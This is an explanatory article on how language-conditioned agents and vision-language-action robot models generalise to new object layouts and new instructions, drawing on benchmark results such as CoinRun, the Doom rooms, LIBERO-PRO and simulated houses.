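# Generalisation to new object placements and to new instructions in language-conditioned agents

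## How agents learn to follow instructions

A language-conditioned agent is a program that receives an instruction in words and an observation, usually a camera image, and chooses actions to carry out the instruction. Some agents steer a character through a small simulated maze, and others move a real robot arm. Early systems parsed the sentence into a formal language and matched its parts to known objects. By 2019 the common approach was to feed both the sentence and the scene into one neural network, as Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues reported in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019). Most of the work they reviewed used sentences that a program generated from templates, because these are easy to produce in large numbers and let researchers control the difficulty.

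Generalisation concerns how a language-conditioned agent behaves in situations that were not in its training. The scene can be new, as when a familiar request comes with the objects in different places, or the request itself can be new. An agent may handle one kind of change well and fail at the other.

### A table, two blocks and a plate

A robot arm beside a table with a red block, a blue block and a plate might be told to "put the red block on the plate". In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm on a similar task. The instructions had the form "put O on R", where O was one of sixteen objects and R was a yellow plate. Each episode, meaning one attempt at the task, used new random positions inside a rectangle on the table.

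A few symbols make it possible to say exactly what the agent should achieve:

- *l* is the instruction, and *e* is the layout: where the blocks, the plate and the arm stand at the start of an episode.
- *s* is the state, meaning the full condition of the scene at one moment. *o* is the observation, the part of the state that reaches the agent, for example a single camera image.
- *a* is an action, such as "move the gripper one centimetre left and keep it open".
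- π(a | o, l) is the policy: the probability that the agent picks action *a*, given observation *o* and instruction *l*.
- G(s, l) is the success predicate. It equals 1 if state *s* satisfies instruction *l*, and 0 if it does not.

The scheme follows Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, except that their *e* also covers the background and the set of objects. The objective is then the expected success of the policy:

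J(π) = E[ Pr( G(sₜ, l) = 1 for some t ≤ H ) ]

The expectation E is over pairs of layout and instruction drawn from a distribution D, H is the time limit, and the probability inside the expectation accounts for randomness in the policy and the physics. In practice, researchers run test episodes and report the success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent carried out the instruction. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing D, because a policy can have J = 0.95 over ten layouts and close to zero over all the layouts that fit on the table.

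G depends on both the instruction and where the objects are, which makes the problem more than ordinary robot control. When the red block is on the plate, G is 1 for "put the red block on the plate" and 0 for "put the blue block on the plate". A good policy needs both the picture and the instruction as inputs, because changing the instruction or moving the red block can change the right action even when the other input stays the same.

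### From pixels and words to motion

Most current agents have three working parts, which *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) describes for robot models. The first, the image encoder, is a neural network that turns the pixels into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each summarising some aspect or region of the picture. The agent also splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then processes all these vectors as one sequence. Each position in the sequence can draw on earlier ones, so the vector for "red" can combine with the vectors for the part of the image that contains something red. The last part, the action output, converts the result into a motor command.

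This design does not guarantee that the agent will connect "red" to the red block. The agent has to learn in training how words link to the objects, properties or actions they refer to. This link is usually called grounding.

In OpenVLA, an open robot model with seven billion parameters, the last step works by treating a movement as a kind of word, as Liu and colleagues describe it. Each number in the motor command (how far to move along each axis, how far to turn, whether to close the gripper) has a normal range in the training data, which the designers divided into 256 equal bins. If sideways movements ranged from −2 to +2 centimetres, each bin would cover about 0.016 centimetres. The bins replace the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary, so the network can output a movement the same way it outputs text. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle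 repeats about six times a second on a good desktop graphics card, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026).

Many newer models output continuous numbers instead of bins. They also predict a chunk of several future actions at once, which Kadam and Parsa describe as standard for robots that handle objects. Chunking makes motion smoother and reduces accumulated errors.

### Trial and error, and imitation

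An untrained network outputs noise. Two methods turn it into a policy, and they differ in what they require from the world.

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training raises the expected total reward over an episode. If the reward is 1 at the moment G first becomes true and 0 at every other time, this expected total equals the success probability J, so the agent trains on the quantity its designers care about. Often the total discounts later rewards slightly, which favours finishing sooner.

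The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. An estimator called the critic predicts how much reward to expect from each situation, and an action's advantage, Â, is how much better things went after the action than the critic predicted. In the second phase, the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

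The trouble is that several rounds of adjustment on one batch can push the policy much too far. PPO limits this. Let *r* be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the batch, is

min( r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

where "clip" holds *r* inside the stated interval and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose that in some situation the arm moved left with probability 0.10 and this turned out well. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective. Raising it beyond 0.12 brings no further gain until the agent has collected new experience. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit.

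PPO needs no demonstrations, but it does need some reward to learn from. An arm moving at random will almost never set the red block on the plate, so nearly every episode scores zero and PPO has no basis for favouring some actions over others. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) describes PPO as very inefficient when rewards are rare or late, or when tasks are long. To address this, Liu and colleagues added a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object, on top of 1.0 for placing it. They also trained the model on 140 demonstrations before trial and error began, which cut the number of steps it needed by about half, though it reached a similar level without them if trained for long enough.

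Imitation learning uses no reward. A person steering the arm, or a planning program with full knowledge of the scene, performs the task many times, and the recordings pair each observation o and instruction l with the action a that the demonstrator took. Training then adjusts the policy π to make those actions as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log π(a | o, l) over the recordings. *RL²-VLA* (2026) describes this as the typical way to train robot models.

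That formula doesn't include G. It scores the policy on how closely it matches the demonstrator, whether or not the matched movement contributed to success. Liu and colleagues found a small example of this. Their planning program sometimes idled, and a model trained on its recordings often got stuck mid-task. They deleted the near-motionless actions, about a third of the total, which largely fixed the problem.

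Errors also compound in imitation learning, a better-known weakness that *dVLA-RL* (2026) gives as the reason for the recent move towards learning from reward. If the gripper drifts a centimetre off any path in the recordings, no demonstration covers the next image. The next action is therefore a little worse, and the one after that starts even further from the demonstrations. An agent that learns by trial and error makes such mistakes during training, so it can learn to recover from them.

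### Vision-language-action models

Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect and contain a narrow range of language, so vision-language-action models (VLAs) also draw on text and captioned images from the web, which are plentiful and cover far more subjects. A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web data to answer questions about pictures. Training then continues on robot data until the network produces motor commands.

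Surveys disagree on what counts as a vision-language-action model (VLA). Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, include any system that takes images and instructions and directly generates control commands, but exclude systems that only choose among ready-made skills. Their definition includes Google's RT-1 (2022). Kadam and Parsa require a pretrained vision-language model, which makes RT-1 a forerunner and its successor, RT-2 (2023), the first VLA. The narrower definition is more useful for questions about language, because a VLA gets most of its vocabulary from the pretrained model.

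Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, either supervised on demonstrations or guided by reward. Kadam and Parsa call supervised fine-tuning the default; reinforcement learning at scale on deployed robots became practical only recently. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 robot episodes, and π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, from about 10,000 hours of robot data. Adapting a trained model to one task takes far fewer resources. The main PPO runs of Liu and colleagues took about 42 hours on a single data-centre processor.

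To test how much web data helps the robot, Physical Intelligence removed parts of the training data of a later model, π0.5. According to Kadam and Parsa, web data mainly helped with objects that were missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. Pretraining also makes it harder to say which instructions are new, because an instruction that appears in no demonstration may still use words that appear many thousands of times in the pretraining captions.

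### What a training score leaves open

Suppose that the red block is at the left edge of the table in every training episode, and the only instruction is "put the red block on the plate". One policy might find the red block in the image and reach for it. Another might reach for the left edge, whatever is there. A third might ignore the instruction. All three take the same actions in training and score perfectly, so further tests on the training layouts with the same instruction can't distinguish them. If the red block is moved to the right, the first policy will still reach for it, while the second will reach for the left edge. Identifying the third requires a different instruction.

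Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this a general form. They describe a family of related environments, in which each member has a label *c*, the context. The context stays fixed during an episode and settles everything about the environment except which actions are available. For the table, *c* is the pair (e, l). Training uses one set of contexts and testing uses another, and the test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training or data from the test contexts before its score counts. The fall in performance from the first set to the second is the generalisation gap:

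gap = J(training contexts) − J(test contexts)

The classic measurements come from CoinRun, a video game without language in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. A program can generate as many different levels as needed. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents with PPO on level sets of different sizes, then tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. They did this with both a small network and a larger one. The scores below are percentages.

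| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Larger network, training | Larger network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

In the small network's columns, the agent with the best training score is the worst on unseen levels, so choosing between these agents by training score would be a mistake. Even a hundred levels left a gap of more than thirty points.

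*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with sixteen games, shows more starkly how misleading training performance can be. The researchers had PPO agents play levels in one fixed order, much as older benchmarks do. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the game in general. Agents that trained on random draws from a fixed set needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones.

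The gap between training and test scores is a poor measure on its own. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, since it is equally bad everywhere, and they recommend reading the gap only alongside the test score. In CoinRun, for example, the small network trained on 16,000 levels and the larger one trained on 4,000 both have gaps below two points, but the larger one scores eight points higher on unseen levels.

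Kirk and colleagues note that one can construct families of tasks in which an agent cannot succeed on new contexts without prior knowledge of them. If no training data of any kind contains the word "trivet", for example, no method will teach an agent to put the red block on one. A fair test has to hold out something the agent could in principle work out from its training data.

Robot benchmarks have often held out almost nothing from training. The most widely reported one is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, on which several VLAs now score between 97% and 99%. Kadam and Parsa observe that some models reach this level with no robot pretraining. Zhou and colleagues explain that this can happen because a LIBERO test task normally has the same instruction, background, objects and success condition as a training task. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to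 notice by eye. When the researchers moved the objects further, OpenVLA and π0, which had learned the tasks from demonstrations and scored above 90% on the standard test, fell to 0%.

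## Two held-out tests: new layouts and new instructions

Moving the objects on LIBERO exposed one weakness of OpenVLA and π0, but it leaves open how they would handle an unfamiliar request with every object in its usual place. Finding out takes a second test, and crossing the two changes gives four conditions:

| | Known instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Known layout | J₀₀ | J₀₁ |
| New layout | J₁₀ | J₁₁ |

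Each J is a success rate. The first subscript is 1 if the layouts are new, and the second is 1 if the instructions are new. Three differences summarise the table:

layout gap = J₀₀ − J₁₀

instruction gap = J₀₀ − J₀₁

interaction = J₁₁ − (J₁₀ + J₀₁ − J₀₀)

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 90% of episodes under training conditions, 70% with the blocks in new positions, and 60% with new instructions. The layout gap is 20 percentage points and the instruction gap is 30. If the two losses simply added up, the arm would succeed in 40% of episodes with both changes at once. If it actually succeeds in only 25%, the interaction is 25 − 40 = −15 percentage points, so combining the changes reduces success by more than the sum of their separate effects.

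A positive interaction can appear even when neither change makes the other easier to handle. In a hypothetical example, an arm must pick out the right object and then reach it, and the two steps fail independently. The arm picks out the right object every time for known requests and 80% of the time for new ones. It reaches the object 90% of the time in known layouts and 50% of the time in new ones. Multiplying these rates gives J₀₀ = 0.90, J₁₀ = 0.50, J₀₁ = 0.72 and J₁₁ = 0.40. The additive prediction is 0.32, so the interaction is +0.08. In the extreme case, the agent always fails once the objects move, so a new request cannot lower its score further.

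A layout and an instruction can also each appear in training but never together. Suppose training always paired layout A with "put the red block on the plate" and layout B with "put the blue block on the plate". A policy that ignored the instruction would then fail when asked for the blue block in layout A. Scores from new pairings therefore shouldn't go into J₀₀.

### Kinds of new instruction

A new instruction can be a rewording of a training instruction or can specify a new goal. In a rewording test, the new sentence *l′* has the same success condition as some training sentence *l*, so G(s, l′) = G(s, l) for every state *s*. For example, "set the red block on the plate" is a rewording of "put the red block on the plate". In a new-goal test, no training instruction has the same success condition. Usually the words are familiar and only their combination is new. For example, an agent that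 has learned to put the red block on the plate and to push the blue block might have to push the red block.

Whether one instruction is a rewording of another can depend on the scene. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, change "put carrot on plate" to "put the orange object on the plate". The two instructions are equivalent as long as nothing else on the table is orange. If there were also a tangerine, putting it on the plate would satisfy the second instruction but not the first.

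Either test can include words that were absent from the agent's training instructions. For example, "crimson" might replace "red" in a request from training, or "trivet" might name a new destination. The agent has to get the meaning of these words from another source.

In *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018) tested an agent on new instructions. The agent moved around a small maze, following commands and answering a simulated teacher's questions. It learned to navigate from rewards and to answer questions from the correct answers. Some held-out commands combined known words in new ways. Others contained a word, such as "watermelon", that had occurred in training only as the answer to a question. With the held-out share set at one half, the agent succeeded on 84.3% of the new combinations and 85.2% of the commands with transferred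 words, compared with 90.5% in the ordinary setting. The agent was designed for this transfer, using the same word vectors to find things in the image and to name them.

### Near and far placements

New positions vary in difficulty too. Suppose the red block stood between 10 and 30 centimetres from the left edge of the table in training. A position of 17.3 centimetres may never have occurred, but it lies between positions that did, so a movement between two practised ones will probably work. An out-of-range placement, such as 45 centimetres, puts the block in a part of the image where the agent has never seen it and requires a reach that the arm has never practised.

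With several objects, the range must also cover their relative positions. If the block was always left of the plate, a layout with the block on the right is out of range, even if each object is somewhere it has been before.

A single score for "new layouts" averages over all the distances by which objects are displaced. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a more informative procedure that displaces the target objects by three amounts and scores each separately. The procedure tests paraphrased instructions on their own, with the object references and the goal unchanged.

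### What each change demands of the agent

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues classify changes by what they do to a policy's inputs and to its correct output. A change is visual if the first images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would now act differently. One change can fall under several of these headings:

| Change | Image | Instruction | Right movement |
|---|---|---|---|
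| Rewording | Same | New | Same |
| New request about objects already in view | Same | New | New |
| Moved object | New | Same | New |
| New object that the instruction names | New | New | New |

Rewording an instruction mainly tests the agent's language understanding. The agent has already learned the correct movement and only has to connect the new wording to it. Moving an object mainly tests vision and movement, because the agent has to find the object again and adapt its reach. A new request about visible objects tests grounding, because the agent must connect the words to the right things and then choose a movement that fits. Replacing "pick carrot" with "pick knife" when both are on the table is a clean example, since the image stays the same and only the instruction changes.

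The last row is the hardest to interpret because replacing a carrot with a zucchini, and the word "carrot" with "zucchini", changes the image, the instruction and the required grip at once. If the success rate then drops, the score alone cannot show whether the agent misread the word, failed to recognise the vegetable or closed the gripper badly. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues mostly test one change at a time to limit this ambiguity.

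They also offer some evidence that the kinds of change should be scored separately. In 885 trials on a real robot arm, they compared OpenVLA, a smaller relative called MiniVLA and a reimplementation of π0, all trained on demonstrations. They then checked whether models that did well on one change also did well on others. For pairs of changes in different categories, the average correlation was 0.02. Pairs in the visual category correlated at 0.84. But purely semantic changes, such as rephrasing a verb or referring to an object by its colour, had an average correlation of −0.07 with one another, so even "understanding new wording" may not be one ability. Correlations across so few models are too rough to treat as measurements, but they are a reason to be cautious about combining scores.

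Whether a task is new also depends on what the training data contains. For a model trained on a million demonstrations, nobody may know whether a lemon ever lay at a certain spot on the table. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, therefore search the training data for the examples most like a test task and have a vision-language model compare them with it. If a demonstration starts from a matching image and shows the right movement, the task is not new. If the right movement appears only in demonstrations that start from different-looking scenes, the task requires visual generalisation. If no demonstration shows the right movement, the task requires behavioural generalisation. In one family of tasks, where the researchers knew the correct labels, the vision-language model classified 92.5% of cases correctly.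 It did worse where the visual differences were subtle.

This scheme labels both a moved lemon and a new request about an unmoved one as behavioural, so it cannot replace the four-way table. It also leaves out pure rewordings, partly because language models can handle those more easily. All three models tested on the real arm were built on pretrained language models but were mostly weak on semantic changes, which gives some reason to doubt that this ability carries over to robots.

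### The Doom rooms

In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, Chaplot, Sathyendra and colleagues (2017) ran an influential early experiment with both known and new instructions. They used the engine of Doom, a first-person shooting game, to build rooms that each held an agent and five objects. Each instruction, such as "Go to the green torch", matched one of the objects. The agent saw the room from its own viewpoint and could turn left, turn right or move forward. An episode ended when the agent reached any object or after 30 steps, and counted as a success only if the agent reached the right object.

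The researchers wrote 70 instructions by hand, using object types, colours and sizes. They trained on 55 and held out 15 that paired an attribute with an object in a combination absent from the training instructions. The program drew a new set of objects for every episode, so "Go to the red object" could mean a keycard in one room and a torch in the next.

There were three levels of difficulty. In easy mode, the agent started from a fixed place and the objects stood at five fixed points in front of it. In medium mode, the objects stood at random places within view. In hard mode, the starting place was random too, and the agent might have to look around to find the target.

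The experiment's main question was how best to combine the instruction with the image. An image encoder turned each view into *d* = 64 feature maps. A feature map is a small grid of numbers that are high wherever the picture contains a certain feature. Call the whole stack x_I, and let x_I[i, j, k] be the number in row *j* and column *k* of map *i*. Another network read the instruction word by word and summarised it as a vector x_L. The simpler way to join them was concatenation:

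M_concat = [ vec(x_I) ; vec(x_L) ]

Here "vec" flattens its input into one long list, and the semicolon joins the two lists end to end. This arrangement does not connect the word "green" with green parts of the picture, so the later layers have to learn every such connection.

The alternative was gated attention. A small layer *h* turns the instruction vector into 64 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature map, and each number multiplies its whole map:

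a_L = h(x_L)

M_GA[i, j, k] = a_L[i] · x_I[i, j, k]

If one map responds to green things, another to red things and a third to pillars, the gates for "Go to the green pillar" might be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. If each map is 1 where its feature is present and 0 elsewhere, the gated values add up to 1.8 at a green pillar, 1.0 at a red pillar and 0.9 at a green torch. The green pillar has the highest total even if the phrase "green pillar" never occurred in training, provided the agent learned "green" and "pillar" from other instructions.

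Chaplot and colleagues inspected the trained network and found gates that roughly corresponded to kinds of object. One opened for armour, another for pillars and a third for a kind of key, and the held-out instructions opened the gates that matched their words. The gated network also had slightly fewer parameters than the concatenating one (3.39 million against 3.44 million), so size does not explain its better results.

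The researchers trained agents from reward with A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared network. They also trained agents by imitation, with a program that knew where everything was and supplied the correct action. In behavioural cloning, this program also steered. In DAgger, the learner steered part of the time, so it received corrections in situations that its own mistakes had produced. Each success rate below comes from 100 test episodes:

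| Training and joining method | Easy, known | Easy, new | Medium, known | Medium, new | Hard, known | Hard, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, concatenation | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Cloning, gated | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| DAgger, concatenation | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| DAgger, gated | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
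| A3C, concatenation | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| A3C, gated | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

"Known" and "new" refer to the instructions. It would be natural to read the "known" columns as a layout test and the "new" columns as an instruction test, but the rooms were new in both. In the four-way table, the two scores are J₁₀ and J₁₁. Since only the instruction differs between them, their difference does isolate the effect of the instruction, as measured in new rooms:

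J₁₀ − J₁₁ = instruction gap − interaction

For the gated A3C agent in hard mode, the instruction gap is 0.83 − 0.73 = 0.10. The layout gap can't be calculated because the experiment has no separate score for known rooms.

Scores fell from 1.00 in easy mode to 0.83 in hard mode because hard mode was a harder task, not because the agents failed to generalise to new layouts. In each mode, the agents trained and were tested under the same rules for placing objects, so the test positions were within the range seen in training.

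### What a hundred episodes can show

A success rate from 100 episodes is partly luck. If the true rate is *p*, the standard error of a rate measured over *n* episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of a difference between two such rates is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For 0.83 against 0.73, the standard error of the difference is √(0.00141 + 0.00197), or about 0.058, so the difference of 0.10 is about 1.7 standard errors. If there were no true difference, one at least this large would occur by chance roughly one time in twelve. For the concatenating A3C agent in medium mode, the difference between 0.80 and 0.54 is 0.26, with a standard error of 0.064. That is about 4 standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

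So the hard-mode comparison alone does not establish that new instructions hurt the gated agent, but the three modes together are much stronger evidence. The gated A3C agents lost 0.19, 0.14 and 0.10, an average of 0.14 with a standard error of about 0.03.

Gating clearly helped in the hard rooms, where the A3C agents scored 0.73 on new instructions with gating and 0.12 without it, a difference of about 11 standard errors. It is far less certain whether gating also reduced the drop in score on new instructions. In easy mode, both A3C agents' scores fell by about the same amount (0.19 and 0.20). In medium mode, the gated agent's score fell by 0.12 less, but that difference combines four noisy scores and is only about 1.4 standard errors.

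In hard mode, the concatenating agent's score fell by only 0.12, but it was just 0.24 even on known instructions, close to the 0.20 that an agent would score by walking to one of the five objects at random.

These standard errors account only for random variation between test episodes. A second training run might produce a somewhat different agent, and 15 held-out instructions are a small sample of the possible combinations. With 400 episodes per score, the difference between 0.83 and 0.73 would be about 3.4 standard errors, but the extra episodes would not reduce the uncertainty from testing only 15 instructions.

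*Attention Based Natural Language Grounding by Navigating Virtual Environment* (Sinha, B and colleagues, 2018) later used the same Doom environment with A3C but combined words and image differently. The network produced five filters from the instruction, each filter marked matching places in the view, and the rest of the network received only the five marked maps. Success rates on known and new instructions were 1.00 and 0.95 in easy mode, 0.92 and 0.90 in medium mode, and 0.86 and 0.83 in hard mode. On average, success fell by about 0.03 on new instructions, against 0.14 for gated attention. If these scores also rest on 100 episodes each, this improvement is about three standard errors averaged over the modes, but less than one in hard mode alone. The rooms were again new in both tests.

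### How new were the fifteen instructions?

The list of 70 instructions contains 16 pairs that differ only in word order, such as "tall green torch" and "green tall torch". If one member of a pair was used in training and the other in the test, the test instruction was a rewording with the same success condition, and an agent could follow it without combining attributes and objects in a new way. Chaplot and colleagues describe the held-out instructions as unseen combinations of attributes and objects, which suggests that both members of each pair were placed in the same set. However, they identify the 15 held-out instructions only by asterisks in their plots of the gates and do not state a rule for the pairs. The test probably used new goals, but the description does not rule out some rewordings.

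The program picked the four wrong objects in each room at random. If the instruction was "Go to the green pillar" and the room had only one pillar, an agent that understood "pillar" and ignored "green" would succeed. A stricter test would always include a red pillar and a green torch, so that neither word was enough by itself.

In a later experiment in the same rooms, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues (2019) divided the instructions more cleanly. In *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning*, they trained agents on the 42 instructions that contain neither "red" nor "pillar" and tested them on the other 28. Both word orders of an instruction therefore fall on the same side of the split. Every test instruction also contains at least one word that is missing from the training instructions, although the agents did encounter these words in the question-answering task they learned at the same time.

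Gated attention scored 0.81 and 0.73 on new combinations in the easy and hard rooms. On instructions with missing words, a gated agent trained with PPO scored 0.27 and 0.18, about as well as picking an object at random. The two experiments differ in both training and tests, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. In a separate simulated house, the gated agent scored 0.98 on training instructions and 0.20 on held-out ones. It had learned to use "red" in questions, but this barely helped it with "red" in an instruction.

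In the same work, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues took an agent of their own design that had never encountered the words "red" or "pillar" in training, and gave it two ready-made detectors, one for red things and one for pillars. With no further training, it succeeded on "Go to the red pillar" in 99% of easy episodes and 82% of hard ones. This suggests that the agent could already walk to a marked object, and that its problem was linking the new words to the things they named.

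### Known houses, new commands

The Doom experiments changed the room in every test, but *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) included one test in familiar surroundings. It used 76 simulated houses and two forms of command, "go to X" for navigation and "move X to Y" for carrying an object somewhere. Of the 1,413 tasks, 1,004 were for training. The "task" test had 236 new tasks in the training houses, with new combinations of objects and places. The "house" test had 173 tasks in houses that were not used in training.

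Fu and colleagues compared two ways of learning from demonstrations. The first was policy cloning, which trained a network to copy the best action in each situation. The second, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), used ten demonstrations per task to infer a reward function: a network that takes a view and a command, and outputs a high number where the command's goal has been reached. A planner then worked out the best actions for that reward. As an upper bound, the researchers also trained a reward network directly on the true rewards, which would not be available in practice. The scores are percentages, averaged over three training runs:

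| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, known houses | New tasks, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| LC-RL, navigation only | 69.7 | 47.8 | 39.4 |
| LC-RL, carrying only | 63.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 |
| Training on true rewards | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The columns correspond to J₀₀, J₀₁ and J₁₁. For LC-RL, the instruction gap is 15.0 points, and moving to a new house as well adds a further loss of 15.5 points. Fu and colleagues have no result for J₁₀, old commands in new houses, so we cannot tell how much of the second loss came from the houses alone and how much from combining a new house with a new command. Chaplot and colleagues' results are missing the whole top row of the four-way table.

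Policy cloning lost fewer points than LC-RL in the last step (11.1 against 15.5), but it started from a much lower score. LC-RL kept 54% of its training score in the new houses, compared with 21% for cloning.

In a new house, the cloned policy had to interpret the command, recognise the objects and find the way from what it saw, whereas LC-RL only had to recognise the goal, because its planner had full information about the house and found the route exactly. LC-RL still dropped from 51.9 to 36.4, so recognising familiar objects in unfamiliar rooms was hard even with perfect route-finding.

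That advantage would be difficult to reproduce in practice. When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with a learner that had to find the route by trial and error, success fell to between 12.9% and 14.9% in all three conditions, even with extra reward that guided it towards the goal.

Navigation and carrying tasks show opposite patterns that are not visible in the combined LC-RL scores. In navigation, new tasks in known houses lowered the score by 21.9 points, and new houses lowered it by only 8.4 more. In carrying, new tasks lowered it by 7.1 points and new houses by 24.6. The navigation results alone might suggest that language was the main difficulty, while the carrying results alone might suggest that it was the surroundings.

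Fu and colleagues describe the commands in the "task" test as novel, but many of the navigation commands must have recurred from house to house. There were 697 navigation tasks, all of the form "go to X", and X had to be one of 14 objects or the name of a familiar place. A "new" navigation command was therefore probably often one that the agent had followed in other houses but had not received in that one. If so, some of the 21.9 points reflect new pairings of known instructions with known houses.

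## Familiar objects in new places

When someone moves the red block to a new place on the table, the agent must find it in an image that looks different, recognise it as the object the instruction names, and move the arm along a path that may not appear in its training data.

Some agents do not locate the object before reaching for it. *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenVLA, which learns from demonstrations, succeeded only when the target was at one of the two positions it had occupied in training. Even there, the success rate never exceeded 50%, because the arm reached for one of the two positions at random, whatever the camera showed.

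Other agents grasp an object, but not the one named in the instruction. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) describes tests of two VLAs, SmolVLA and π0.5, that learned from demonstrations to pick one named object out of several. The tests scored reaching, grasping any object, and full success separately. When the objects were shifted moderately around their usual places, extra demonstrations made the arms better at grasping, but the choice of object still depended mainly on the region of the table rather than the instruction.

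An agent can also know where to go without having learned the movement to get there. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for teaching robots from recordings of people, includes a stacking task in which the human demonstrations covered the whole table and the robot demonstrations did not. The test put the object on the left side, where only people had handled it. One method, GHOST, uses the human recordings to choose a subgoal, but the network that moves the arm towards the subgoal learns only from robot data. GHOST did worse at the new positions than Point Policy, which can learn movements from both humans and robots because it describes them in a common format. *H2RBench* suggests the narrow robot data as a possible explanation but does not isolate its effect.

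### How LIBERO-PRO moves the objects

Zhou and colleagues found that the performance of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed on rearranged LIBERO tasks in LIBERO-PRO, their extended version of the benchmark. They measure the difference between LIBERO's standard test positions and its training positions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and for standard LIBERO it is close to 0.

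LIBERO-PRO keeps the forty original tasks, ten in each of four suites, and changes one thing at a time. For the position change, Zhou and colleagues defined new regions of the scene for the movable objects. This changed the objects' absolute and relative positions but kept the task physically possible. The instruction and the success condition stayed the same, so the change tests generalisation to a new layout.

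The task change tests new goals by replacing the target object or the action, as when "pick up the bottle" becomes "pick up the bowl". Every object and action in these new tasks appears somewhere in the training set. Three other changes alter the objects' appearance, the wording of the instruction (three paraphrases per task) and the background.

Zhou and colleagues ran 50 episodes per task on OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all fine-tuned on demonstrations. OpenVLA had a separate version for each suite, while π0 and π0.5 each used a single version throughout. OpenVLA and π0 averaged 0.00 on every suite after either the position change or the task change, although π0 did manage a success rate of 0.10 on two of its forty rearranged tasks. The other averages were:

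| Suite | OpenVLA, standard | π0, standard | π0.5, standard | π0.5, objects moved | π0.5, task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Spatial | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Object | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Long tasks | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The 0.38 on the goal suite is an average of nearly all-or-nothing scores on individual tasks. With the objects moved, π0.5 scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on four tasks, such as putting the cream cheese in the bowl, and 0.00 on the other six, which included turning on the stove and putting the bowl on the plate.

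The average of 0.38 is imprecise because the suite contains only ten rearrangements and the scores differ widely between them. Its standard error is about 0.15, so a different choice of new positions could easily have produced 0.25 or 0.50. The scores for individual tasks are more precise because each task was run for 50 episodes. With no successes in 50, for example, the true rate is probably below about 6%.

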